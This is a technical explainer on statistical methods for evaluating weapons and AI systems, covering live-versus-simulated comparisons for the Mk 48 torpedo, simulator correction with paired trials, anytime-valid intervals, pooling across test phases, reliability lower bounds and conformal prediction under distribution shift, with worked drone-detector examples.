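The US Navy wants to use simulated torpedo runs to supplement or replace some of its tests in the water. Simulation cannot replace all of these tests because the law requires operational testing to include live results. *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data* (Metts and Miller, 2023) describes a way to compare live runs of the Mk 48 Mod 7 torpedo with simulated runs from a facility at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center.

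They fit one logistic regression to the live data and another to the simulated data. Each has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of a hit, the x's are conditions such as depth, and the β's are coefficients estimated from the data. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. If the simulator is right, both regressions should have the same coefficients apart from random variation.

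The simulated runs covered two versions of the torpedo's software, APB 4 and APB 5, but the live runs covered only APB 5. Metts and Miller do not publish the torpedo's coefficients, so the numbers here are invented. Let d be the depth in hundreds of metres, and let A be 1 for APB 5 and 0 for APB 4:

- live: 1.0 − 0.4d
- simulated: 0.5 + 0.9A − 0.3d

The live constant of 1.0 describes APB 5, while the simulated constant of 0.5 describes APB 4, so comparing them directly would mix the two versions. Setting A to 1 makes the simulated model describe APB 5 as well and gives 1.4 − 0.3d. Its constant then differs from the live one by 0.4, and its coefficient on d differs by 0.1.

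The same fix works for a numerical condition that never varied in the live tests. If every live shot took place at a depth of 200 metres, the evaluator would multiply the simulated depth coefficient by 2 and add the result to the constant.

The Wald-type test measures whether the differences are large compared with their uncertainty. With a single coefficient, the evaluator would square the difference and divide it by the sum of the two estimates' variances. For several coefficients, the formula is

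W = (b_sim − b_live)ᵀ V⁻¹ (b_sim − b_live)

where the b's are lists of coefficients, ᵀ turns a column into a row, and V is the sum of the two models' covariance matrices, which record how uncertain the estimates are and how their errors are related. Suppose V has variances of 0.30 for the constant and 0.05 for depth, with a covariance of −0.10. Then W is 3.8. If the simulator were right, W would be at least that large about 15% of the time, so the test finds no significant difference at the usual 5% or 10% level.

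Metts and Miller keep the APB 4 simulations because they make up a substantial part of the data. In the invented example, these runs help to estimate the effect of depth, but only if depth affects both versions equally. If it doesn't, the regression needs a separate depth coefficient for each version, and the APB 4 runs lose most of their value for this comparison.

The fix also cannot replace the missing live shots. Even if the models agree, Metts and Miller would accredit the simulator only for APB 5 and other conditions that appear in both datasets.

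### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The two invented torpedo models pass the test, but their predictions differ enough to matter to a submarine commander. At a depth of 300 metres, the live model predicts hits 45% of the time and the simulated one 62%. The test does not detect this difference because the live coefficients are too uncertain.

Metts and Miller used artificial data with known coefficients to measure how often their test misses a real difference. They set all the coefficients to 0.1 for the simulator and 0.2 for the live trials. They call this difference small, but in the middle of the tested range it corresponds to a success rate of 66% in the simulator and 79% in live trials. They set the test's false-alarm rate at 10%.

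| Live runs | Simulated runs | Real difference detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 10% | 5% |
| 400 | 600 | 98% | 9% |

With 60 live runs, a large number for torpedo trials, the test detected the difference only about 10% of the time. A second version, the score-type test, detected it 43% of the time with the same number of runs and raised false alarms 13% of the time. But when live results varied much more than simulated ones, the score-type test raised false alarms in about 32% of cases, even with 400 live runs. Live results can vary more just because testers cannot control sea conditions, so the score-type test may reject a simulator that predicts the average correctly.

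Estimating the gap between simulated and live results, and comparing it with a tolerance set in advance, is more useful than only testing whether the gap is statistically significant. Suppose a drone detector finds 850 of 1,000 simulated drones and 15 of 20 real ones, and the tolerance is 10 percentage points. The difference is not statistically significant (the p-value is about 0.2). But the 95% confidence interval for the live rate runs from 32 points below the simulated rate to 4 points above it, so these trials cannot establish that the simulator is within the tolerance. Even if the simulated rate exactly matched the true live rate, testers would need about 150 live runs for an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval falls within 10 points of the simulated rate.

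Very large samples can cause the opposite problem. If the detector finds 8,500 of 10,000 simulated drones and 1,660 of 2,000 real ones, the 2-point difference is statistically significant, but its interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points, well within the tolerance. DoD also distinguishes statistical from practical significance, and treats a hypothesis test as an aid to the decision rather than the decision itself.

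As in the comparison of test sites, errors in different conditions can cancel out in the average, so testers should also compare live and simulated results separately for each condition.

### Correcting simulated runs with paired trials

In a paired trial, testers record both a live result Y and a simulated result f for the same situation. The average live result equals the average simulated result plus the average difference between the two:

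E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

Here E means the average over all the situations that the evaluator cares about. Thousands of cheap simulated runs can provide the first term on the right, and a small number of paired trials can provide the second. The estimate is therefore

(average of N extra simulated runs) + (average of Y − f over n paired trials)

This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, because the second term removes the bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea from prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine-learning predictions with a few correct answers.

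Suppose testers fly 50 paired trials of a drone detector:

| | Real detector finds the drone | Real detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated detector finds it | 30 | 5 |
| Simulated detector misses it | 1 | 14 |

The real detector found 31 of 50 drones (62%) and the simulated one found 35 (70%), so the correction is −8 points. In 1,000 extra simulated situations, the simulated detector found 660 drones (66%). The corrected estimate is 66 − 8 = 58%. This is lower than the 62% from the live trials because the simulated detector did better on those 50 situations than on the extra 1,000, which suggests that the 50 were slightly easier than average.

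The variance of the estimate is

s²(Y − f)/n + s²(f)/N

where s² is the variance of individual results. For the 50 pairs, s²(Y − f) is 0.114, while the live results alone have a variance of 0.236. The approximate 95% interval is 58% ± 10 points, compared with 62% ± 13 points from the live trials alone. Testers would need more than 90 live trials to get the narrower interval without a simulator.

Even an unlimited number of simulated runs would narrow the interval only from ±9.8 to ±9.3 points. The extra runs would eliminate the second part of the variance but leave the first, which depends on the number of pairs and on how much the gap varies from one situation to the next. A gap that varies unpredictably is much worse than a constant one, even if it averages zero, because a few pairs are enough to measure a constant gap.

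The correlation ρ between live and simulated results determines whether the simulator helps. The variance of the difference is

s²(Y − f) = s²(Y) + s²(f) − 2ρ s(Y) s(f)

With plenty of simulated runs, the corrected estimate is more precise than live trials alone only if the variance of the differences between paired live and simulated results is smaller than s²(Y). This requires a correlation of ρ > s(f) / (2 s(Y)), which is 0.5 if live and simulated results vary equally. The correlation in the example is about 0.75. An evaluator can lower the threshold by giving the simulator less weight, but choosing that weight from a few pairs makes the interval's coverage harder to guarantee.

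The method also depends on how testers chose the paired situations. The simple average works if they are a random sample of the situations in the extra simulations, and the extra simulations represent the mission. Testers who follow the advice to concentrate live trials where the simulator is most sensitive do not have a random sample. Suppose the simulator overstates performance by 2 points in clear weather and 20 points in fog. If fog makes up 10% of missions but half the paired trials, the simple average gives a correction of 11 points, while weighting by mission shares gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points. The evaluator should calculate a correction for each class of conditions and weight it by that class's share of missions.

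Developers may also use the paired trials to improve the simulator. The evaluator then needs new pairs to test it, or at least pairs the developers have not seen, just as a fine-tuned recogniser needs a separate test sample.

### SureSim's table-top experiments

Badithela and colleagues tried their method, SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up objects from a table. In the first experiment, the arm's software had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. The team tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The arm scored 0 for failing to grasp an object, 1 for completing the task, and an intermediate score for partial success.

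The team built the simulated counterparts by generating a 3D model of each object from a photograph and copying the table, cameras and starting positions. Tiny changes in position can decide whether a grasp succeeds, so they ran the simulator from 20 slightly different positions for each real one and averaged the scores. This made the simulated result less dependent on luck without extra live trials.

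| | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average live score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correlation between live and simulated scores | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of live scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Live trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

The first experiment used 60 paired trials and up to 700 extra simulations. SureSim's 90% confidence interval had an average width of 0.16, compared with 0.187 for live trials alone. The rough variance formula would give widths of about 0.10 and 0.14, respectively. The published intervals are wider because they come from a stricter method, whose guarantee holds for small samples and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

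In the second and third experiments, a general-purpose robot model called π₀ controlled the arm. The third left out a difficult starting position, and the arm nearly always succeeded. The few differences between live scores were almost unrelated to the simulated scores, and subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance. SureSim therefore gave no improvement over live trials alone. The same could easily happen with a mature weapon that rarely fails, unless the simulator can predict which situations cause the failures.

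In another run of the second experiment, the team increased the number of simulations to 50,000 by reusing objects. SureSim's intervals did not shrink noticeably after the first 5,000 simulations, as the variance formula predicts.

An evaluator should not calculate intervals with and without the simulator and then report the narrower one, because that gives the procedure two chances to be wrong. Badithela and colleagues also offer a version that divides the permitted error between the two methods, which for a 90% interval means 7.5% for SureSim and 2.5% for live trials alone.

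The experiments did not fully meet SureSim's sampling assumption. The paired objects were real toys, but the extra simulated objects came from an online collection that the team had filtered for similar shapes and categories. In the second experiment, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the others. If the online objects were harder than the toys, the corrected estimate would be about 5 points too low for the toys. The difference could also be due to chance.

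These were short, repeatable tasks on a table, with good cameras and nobody trying to interfere. The results don't establish whether a simulator of a drone in wind and jamming would reach a correlation of 0.7, so its evaluator has to check with paired trials of that drone.

### Simulation-gap functions

A single average correction is not enough for a robot that has to avoid obstacles, because it needs to know how large the gap could be at each point on its route. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, calculate a limit that depends on the robot's state x (such as its position and heading) and the command u it receives:

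|average next state in the simulator − next state in the simple model| ≤ γ(x, u)

The simple model is a set of equations that predicts the robot's motion, and γ is the gap function. The team samples many states and runs a detailed simulator 1,000 times for each combination of state and command. They fit γ to the observed gaps, then add a margin for random error and another for states between the sampled ones. They then design a controller that treats the gap as an unpredictable disturbance of up to that size and plans a route that stays safe under any such disturbance.

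They tried this in simulation on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. From one starting position, an earlier controller, which ignored randomness in the simulator, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new controller hit none in 1,000 runs.

Sangeerth and colleagues also state a 95.95% guarantee that the robot's average path meets the specification. The proof does not support this, because it limits the chance of error for each state and command separately, and the chance of an error in at least one of them can be much higher. The collision-free runs are better evidence, but only for that starting position.

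More importantly for field use, both sides of this comparison are computer models. The gap between the detailed simulator and a real robot could be larger, and the team leaves measuring it to future work. Placing a real robot in thousands of exact states and repeating each command 1,000 times would be difficult. With fewer measurements, an evaluator could estimate a rougher gap function, for instance one based on wind speed, and use the simulator only where the gap is small enough.

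### Intervals that stay valid as trials accumulate

Live trials produce results one at a time, and testers often want to stop as soon as the result is clear. Ordinary confidence intervals don't guarantee their stated coverage when testers do this. If they calculate a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points during a test, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 19%.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, describe intervals that remain valid however often testers look at them. They use hypothetical bets, like the detector in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*. For every possible success rate m, the evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets against m being the true rate. After each trial with result y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the stake is multiplied by

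1 + λ(y − m)

where the evaluator chooses the size of the bet, λ, before the trial. If m is the true rate, the bet is fair, so the stake again has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The 95% interval at any moment consists of all the rates whose stakes are still below 20.

If the evaluator bets against a success rate of 50% with λ = 1, each success multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each failure halves it. Eight successes in a row raise the stake from 1 to 25.6, which rules out 50%.

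A simulator can help choose the size of the bet. If it predicts a success rate of 90%, Chen and Weng's formula gives λ = 1.6, so each success multiplies the stake by 1.8. Six successes in a row are now enough to rule out 50%, because they raise the stake to 34. If the simulator wrongly predicts 50%, λ is zero and the stake never grows, so the evaluator cannot rule out 50%. If it predicts 10%, the evaluator bets the wrong way and loses most of the stake with each success. In both cases the interval stays too wide, but the 95% guarantee still holds, because the bet is fair whenever m is the true success rate.

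Chen and Weng suggest using several simulators and gradually giving more weight to those whose predictions fit the live results. This helps if at least one of the simulators is good. So far they have demonstrated the method only on synthetic examples. Their guarantee also assumes that live trials are independent draws from one unchanging set of conditions. That assumption would fail if testers flew the easy trials first and stopped before the hard ones, or if the contractor updated the software halfway through.

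### Pooling results from successive test phases

By the time a system reaches operational testing, the contractor and the government's developmental testers may already have run hundreds of trials. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving Systems* that their team developed Bayesian methods to combine these results with those from simulations, live-fire tests and operational tests. In Bayesian statistics, the evaluator expresses existing knowledge as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with new data.

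Freeman and Wach (2023), in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, set out the calculation for a success rate. The evaluator chooses a starting estimate p₀ and a weight N₀, which is the number of trials that the starting estimate counts for. After s successes and f failures, the new estimate is

(p₀N₀ + s) / (N₀ + s + f)

Suppose a recogniser succeeded in 190 of 200 contractor trials and 85 of 100 developmental trials, which is 91.7% overall. In operational testing, it succeeds in 14 of 20. The result depends heavily on the weight of the earlier trials:

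| Weight of the 300 earlier trials | Estimated success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (counted in full) | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| 20 | 81% | 67% to 91% |
| 0 | 70% | 49% to 87% |

If the requirement is 80%, the recogniser passes easily when every trial counts equally, even though it failed nearly a third of the most realistic trials. If its true success rate in the field is 70%, the pooled estimate would not fall below 80% until after about 350 operational trials. The narrow range in the first row is also misleading, because it is valid only if all 320 trials measured the same success rate.

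That assumption is doubtful. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, point out that the three phases have different aims, testers and degrees of realism, and that controlled early tests may not match performance in the field. The software may also have changed between phases. If a contractor fixed the faults that early trials exposed, the old results could be too pessimistic.

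Before pooling, an evaluator can check whether the results are compatible. If the true rate were 91.7%, the chance of 14 or fewer successes in 20 would be about 1 in 200. A conflict this clear is a reason to investigate what changed between the phases instead of averaging the results. Without an obvious conflict, the evaluator still has to choose a weight, preferably before seeing the operational results, because afterward it would be easy to pick one that lets the system pass.

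Freeman and Wach also propose linking the phases through conditional probabilities, without assuming that they have the same success rate. Suppose the simulated recogniser succeeds in 90% of situations. If the fielded one succeeds in 80% of those and in 30% of the rest, its overall rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. Estimating the 80% and 30% requires testing both systems in the same situations, and these figures may change with the weather or the enemy. Freeman and Wach describe a test bed with football videos, cars and two small commercial drones, but do not estimate these probabilities for a military system.

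Another way to set the weight is to use records from similar systems. Suppose that, for past recognisers, the true operational rate typically differed from the earlier results by about 8 percentage points in either direction. A prior centred on 91.7% with a standard deviation of 8 points would then give the 300 earlier trials the weight of about 11 operational ones. Running another thousand trials in the laboratory would not increase that weight.

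## Bounding operational performance from narrower tests

A commander who relies on a drone detector needs to know how badly it might do on missions, so the evaluator should supply a lower bound on the detection rate as well as an estimate. The evaluator calculates this bound by taking the detection rate measured in tests and subtracting allowances for chance, for untested conditions, and for the possibility that the detector does worse in the field even when all the recorded conditions match those of the tests.

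### Allowing for chance

If a system succeeds in all of n independent trials, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is

0.05^(1/n)

When a system succeeds in all n trials, the lower bound on its reliability at 95% confidence is the success rate at which n successes in a row would happen by luck only 5% of the time. For 59 trials the bound is just over 95%, so 59 straight successes support a claim of 95% reliability at 95% confidence. For 20 trials it is 86%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 83% for the same 20 successes because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the lower side. It also warns that such limits do not establish robustness to distribution shift. For example, if all 59 trials took place in clear weather, the result applies only to clear weather.

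The 59-trial rule rejects many good systems. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. Testers can support the same claim with 93 trials and at most one failure, which raises this system's chance of passing to 76%, or with 124 trials and at most two failures, which raises it to 87%. But they have to choose the plan in advance, because extending a 59-trial test after a failure would give the system a second chance to pass.

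For any other number of failures, the evaluator can use the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit. It is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have exactly the permitted probability, such as 5%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to test control software whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. The paper counts a run as failed if the software misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit, because software that ends every run early could otherwise have a perfect safety record. It repeats the test at many levels of sensor and actuator noise, and approves a level only if the upper limit on the failure rate is below a set threshold. The stated confidence applies to each noise level separately, so a few approvals could be wrong when many levels are tested.

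### A lower bound for the drone detector

The hypothetical drone detector found 85% of drones on the range, and the transport formula predicted 68.5% on missions if it finds none in snow. To allow for chance, the evaluator replaces each class's measured rate with a lower limit. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one:

measured rate − √(ln(1/a) / (2n))

where a is the permitted chance of error. For all three limits to hold together with 95% confidence, the evaluator splits the 5% between them. Each class gets a = 0.05/3 = 1/60, so the margin is √(ln(60)/(2n)).

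| Visibility | Found on the range | Hoeffding limit | Exact binomial limit | Share on missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 114 of 120 | 82% | 89% | 30% |
| Medium | 48 of 60 | 62% | 67% | 40% |
| Low | 8 of 20 | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| Snow | not tested | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Weighted total | | 51% | 57% | |

Assuming that the detector fails completely in snow is harsh, but the tests provide no evidence for a higher performance figure. An evaluator would need other evidence to justify one, such as trials of a similar detector.

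The exact limits are tighter because they account for the fact that a rate near 95% varies less by chance than one near 50%, whereas Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of trials. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful because it works for any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for average rewards and use the exact limit for failures.

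If the planners fix the mission shares in advance, the evaluator can also apply Hoeffding's inequality once, to the weighted total. The margin is then

√(ln(20)/2 × Σ (share² / n)) = 9 points

which gives a bound of 59%. It is higher because low results in all three classes at once are unlikely. The separate limits have another advantage, however. They hold together, so planners can combine them with any mix of conditions, even one they choose after seeing the results. Whichever method the evaluator prefers, it is best to choose it before the trials. The calculations below use the separate Hoeffding limits.

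### Allowing for imperfect invariance

The 51% bound assumes that pixels and contrast account for every difference that affects detection. An evaluator who doubts this can allow for the possibility that the rate in each class may be some number of points lower in the field. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) supports such an allowance because it describes a gap between the reliability of US defence systems in developmental and in operational testing. This gap makes it hard to judge from the earlier tests whether a system will be acceptable in the later ones.

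If the detection rate for each tested class may be 10 points lower on missions, the limits fall to 72%, 52% and 0%. The last is 0% because a detection rate cannot be negative. The bound is then 0.3 × 72 + 0.4 × 52, or about 42%. The bound is 46% with an allowance of 5 points and 35% with an allowance of 20.

The range data cannot determine the right allowance. The best guide is records of how far similar detectors fell short in the field. Without such records, the evaluator can work backwards from the requirement. If the unit needs a detection rate of at least 40%, the bound meets it as long as no class is more than 13 points worse in the field than on the range. Engineers may find it easier to judge whether a 13-point drop is plausible than to predict the size of the drop.

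The mission shares need an allowance too. Suppose that 10% of missions have low visibility instead of high:

| Allowance included | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None (range score) | 85% |
| Mission mix, with snow counted as failure | 68.5% |
| Chance | 51% |
| Rates 10 points worse in the field | 42% |
| Another 10% of missions with low visibility instead of high | 35% |

The 95% confidence covers only the allowance for chance. The other rows depend on judgements about snow, the field and the weather, and their probabilities are unknown. An evaluator should therefore report the 42% together with those judgements, not as a "95% bound" on its own.

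### Where extra trials help most

Suppose the testers can afford 40 more trials and expect the same detection rates as before, plus 60% in snow. The bound, without the 10-point allowance, would become:

| Condition for the 40 extra trials | New bound |
|---|---|
| High visibility | 51.3% |
| Medium visibility | 52.5% |
| Low visibility | 53.5% |
| Snow | 53.8% |

High visibility is the easiest condition to arrange, but it already has 120 trials. Snow trials raise the bound the most here, even though the evaluator has to split the 5% between four classes, which widens the other margins. If the detector finds fewer than about 23 of the 40 drones in snow, the low-visibility trials would have been the better choice. If it finds fewer than about 12, the snow trials slightly lower the bound. They would still be worth flying, because the unit would learn that it needs another way to spot drones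 in snow.

Dividing the original 200 runs differently among the visibility classes could also have raised the bound. With Hoeffding margins, the best number of runs in a class is proportional to the class's mission share raised to the power ⅔. That gives 67 runs in high visibility, 81 in medium and 52 in low, and the bound would have been 53% with the same detection rates. Pairing live trials with simulated ones, as in SureSim, could improve precision if the live and simulated results are closely correlated.

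### Effective sample size

Reweighting results from the range to match the mission makes some runs count more than others, which reduces the information they provide. Each run's weight is its class's share on missions divided by its share on the range. That is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for high visibility, 1.33 for medium and 2 for low. The effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

where the sums run over all the trials. Here Σw is 180 and Σw² is 216.7, so the effective sample size is about 150. The 200 range trials are roughly as informative about the tested mission conditions as 150 trials in the right proportions would be.

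The loss grows quickly when missions concentrate in conditions that are rare in the tests. If 80% of missions had low visibility and the rest were split evenly between the other two classes, the 200 trials would be worth only 31, because the precision would depend almost entirely on the 20 low-visibility runs.

A large weight does much less harm when it applies to a rare condition. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a group that makes up 0.05% of the test data but 1% of the cases in use. Its members get a weight of about 21. A cautious method that uses only the largest weight would divide the sample size by about 21, but by the formula above, the effective sample size falls by only a sixth.

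Trials that resemble each other also provide less information. If testers fly m runs a day and results from the same day have a correlation r, n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With ten runs a day and a correlation of 0.2, 200 runs are worth 71. The 59-trial rule would need about 165 runs under the same conditions. The weather is only one cause of such correlation, and *Physical AI* also lists shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation.

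### Three ways to bound performance with partial knowledge

Subtracting 10 points everywhere is crude, because it takes no account of what the evaluator knows about the differences between range and mission. Three methods use such knowledge in different forms:

| Method | Inputs | Guarantee | Assumption that test data cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial transportability | Test data and a causal diagram that marks what may differ | Worst average performance compatible with both | Everything left unmarked stays the same |
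| Worst case within a distance | Test error and a limit on the transfer distance | Worst average performance in any environment within that distance | The mission lies within the distance |
| Conformal prediction with weights | Test cases with correct answers, and the relative frequency of each condition on missions | A range around each prediction that contains the true value at a stated rate | The link between conditions and outcomes stays the same |

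### Partial transportability

A result is transportable if the evaluator can compute its exact value on missions from the diagram and the test data. Often these determine only a range. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) search all the causal models that match the diagram and the test data, and report the worst average error that any of them allows.

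The search seems impossible, since hidden causes can take any form. But with simple variables, all hidden causes together can have only a few effects. Suppose the records contain only whether a drone was camouflaged and whether the detector found it. Whatever the hidden causes are, each flight belongs to one of four response types:

- found either way
- missed either way
- found only without camouflage
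- found only with camouflage

Suppose the detector finds 90% of plain drones and 60% of camouflaged ones, and testers decide at random which drones to camouflage. The two rates add up to 150%, so at least 50% of flights are of the type "found either way". Even if the enemy camouflages exactly those drones that camouflage would hide, the detector will find at least 50% of drones on missions, provided that the mix of response types is the same as in the tests.

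If the testers let the pilots choose whether to use camouflage, the same records provide no useful bound. Every drone that was found might have escaped if its pilot had made the opposite choice, and an enemy who always made that opposite choice would then never be found. Assigning camouflage at random therefore raises the bound from 0% to 50% without any extra flights.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that, for variables with a limited number of values, the search over response types gives the tightest possible bound. Images have too many response types to search, so the researchers represent the causal mechanisms with neural networks. The networks for test and mission share parameters wherever the diagram has no mark. Training then adjusts the remaining parameters to make the system's error as large as possible while matching the test data.

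In one experiment, classifiers had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digits' colour agreed with the correct answer 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. The diagram allowed this link to change in any way, but nothing else. The worst-case errors were:

| Training method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% |
| Training for the worst of the known environments | 90% |
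| Invariant risk minimization | 65% |
| Training on grey images | 25% |

Random guessing would give a 50% error, so the first three classifiers could do worse than chance if the colours changed. The team's own training method repeatedly generates the worst environment for the current classifier and trains on it as well. It also reached about 25%, but it had the advantage of using the diagram, which the other methods could not.

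In a simulated example, choosing between two classifiers by test scores alone would have meant picking the one with the much higher worst-case error. That classifier had errors of 1% and 4% in two training environments but a worst-case error of 90%. The other had errors of 3% and 5%, and its worst case was about 5%.

The guarantee applies in the limit of unlimited data, so an evaluator with 200 trials also needs to allow for chance. The neural version will also understate the worst case if its search stops before it finds the worst environment. The team repeated one of its searches ten times from different starting points, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

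Different test sites may support different ranges. The method in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) combines them by taking the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. If one site supports 40% to 80% and another supports 55% to 95%, the combined range is 55% to 80%. A site that supports no bound leaves the range unchanged.

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies the best worst-case performance any model could reach. In its linear model, the training environments vary in some directions but not in others, much as desert ranges vary in heat but never have snow. The data therefore only partly determine the effect of a change in the missing directions, so no algorithm can reduce its worst-case error below a certain level. On gene-expression data, existing methods fell further behind the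 best achievable result as more of the test data came from unseen environments. A method that accounted for the missing directions did better.

### Worst case within a set distance

An evaluator without a causal diagram can instead assume that the mission lies within a certain transfer distance of the tests. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive the worst average error in any such environment, using the Hellinger distance ρ. If ε is the error rate in the tests, the error elsewhere is at most

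ε + 2C √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε)

where C = (1 − ρ²) √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)). The formula holds as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √ε. Unlike the Ben-David bound, it needs no measure of how flexible the network is, only its error rate.

For the drone detector, ε is 15%:

| Distance | Highest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 81% |

The distance between the range's mix of visibility classes and the mission's, including snow, is 0.30. With this distance, the formula gives a lower bound of 46% on the share of drones the detector finds in the mission. To allow for chance as well, the evaluator can use the upper confidence limit on the range error, about 20%, which lowers the bound to about 40%.

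This bound covers any change within the given Hellinger distance, including new camouflage, and doesn't require a separate rate for each class. But the distance of 0.30 reflects only the visibility classes. Including more detail in the comparison, such as the drones' paint, could increase the distance but not reduce it. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data remains largely an open problem. For images as different as desert and snow, the distance is close to 1, and this bound is as useless as the Ben-David bound.

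In tests on 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes in image and text datasets, the bounds held, usually with a clear gap between the bound and the actual error. Some of the gap arises because the formula also allows for changes much stranger than a new mix. The bound was quite tight in another test, which mixed ordinary coloured digits with colour-swapped ones for a classifier that relied on colour. If such a classifier is always right on ordinary digits and always wrong on swapped ones, and 10% of digits are swapped, its error is 10%, exactly the figure the formula gives.

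A simpler bound, in *When Better Gets Worse* (2026), limits the change in the average error to

√(variance of the error × χ²)

where χ² is the chi-squared distance. For a change of mix, 1 + χ² is the number of trials divided by the effective sample size, or 200/150 here. The error rate could therefore rise by up to 21 points, and the detector would find at least 64% of drones in the tested conditions. The transport formula puts the rate there at 76%, so the simpler bound is loose. It also cannot include snow, because χ² is infinite if missions contain a condition that the tests lack.

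Other methods use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data would have to move to turn one environment into the other. A slight blur moves every image a little, so this distance can be small where the Hellinger distance is large. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to bound the performance of control systems in new environments, with a larger penalty for controllers that react strongly to small changes. This sensitivity is hard to calculate for a large neural network. Weber and colleagues compared their formula with two Wasserstein bounds on small networks, and both Wasserstein bounds became loose as the networks grew.

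### Conformal prediction under a changed mix

Conformal prediction puts a range around each individual prediction instead of bounding an average error rate. Suppose the detector also estimates a drone's distance. Testers compare its estimates with the true distance in 120 calibration runs that played no part in training, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, they take the 115th error (0.95 × 121, rounded up). If that error is 60 metres, they report every later estimate with a range of ±60 metres.

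The range contains the true distance at least 95% of the time on average, if missions and calibration runs come from the same mix of conditions. Suppose, however, that 100 of the runs took place in clear air and 20 in haze. Five errors exceeded 60 metres:

- clear air: 70 metres
- haze: 80, 90, 110 and 150 metres

If half the missions are hazy, about 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5% of the true distances will fall outside ±60 metres, about twice the permitted share. Weighting the runs as before, by 0.6 in clear air and 3 in haze, corrects this. The method also adds the new case's weight to the total and treats its error as if it might be infinitely large. The range must then cover errors that make up 95% of the total weight, which widens it to ±110 metres.

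With only five hazy runs, each would have a weight of 10.5. A new hazy case would then make up 9% of the total weight, more than the permitted 5%, so no finite range would be wide enough. The method would give no range, and the evaluator would know that the calibration data include too few hazy runs.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the testers might have collected. Pournaderi points out that, without a shift, about half of large calibration sets give less than 95% coverage. To be 95% sure that their own set gives at least 95% coverage, testers with 1,000 calibration runs would have to aim for about 96.1% by taking the 962nd smallest error. When the weights go up to 4, any such correction requires at least 1,100 runs under one of Pournaderi's bounds.

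The weights are usually estimates. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps very large weights and slightly raises the target coverage to compensate. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), reweighting reversed most of the loss in accuracy that occurred when irrelevant requests to a text classifier became more common. The share of the classifier's answers that were correct rose from 75% to 94%, although it now answered only 46% of requests. Reweighting could not help when the correct answers changed but the inputs looked the same, because it corrects only for changes in the inputs.

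Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 ways of calculating ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, using seven engineering datasets. On new data from the same conditions, the conformal methods always covered at least 94.6% of true values. The hardest tests used conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, such as hotter weather or a new engine fault, and average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an answer. In one case, when predicting the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in the training data, two methods kept predicting the value they had learned for the most heavily glazed training buildings. Their ranges contained the true value at most 4% of the time.

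The weighted conformal method abstained on 85% of cases in the hardest tests. Abstaining is the right response to conditions missing from the calibration data, but it leaves the user without a prediction. The answers it did give were not always reliable. For old concrete, it answered 3% of cases and covered the true outcome in only 67% of those. It did better when the new inputs resembled the old ones but their relationship to the outcome had changed. For engines with a new fault, it answered 63% of cases and covered the true outcome in 97% of those. The method's guarantee does not apply to such changes, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

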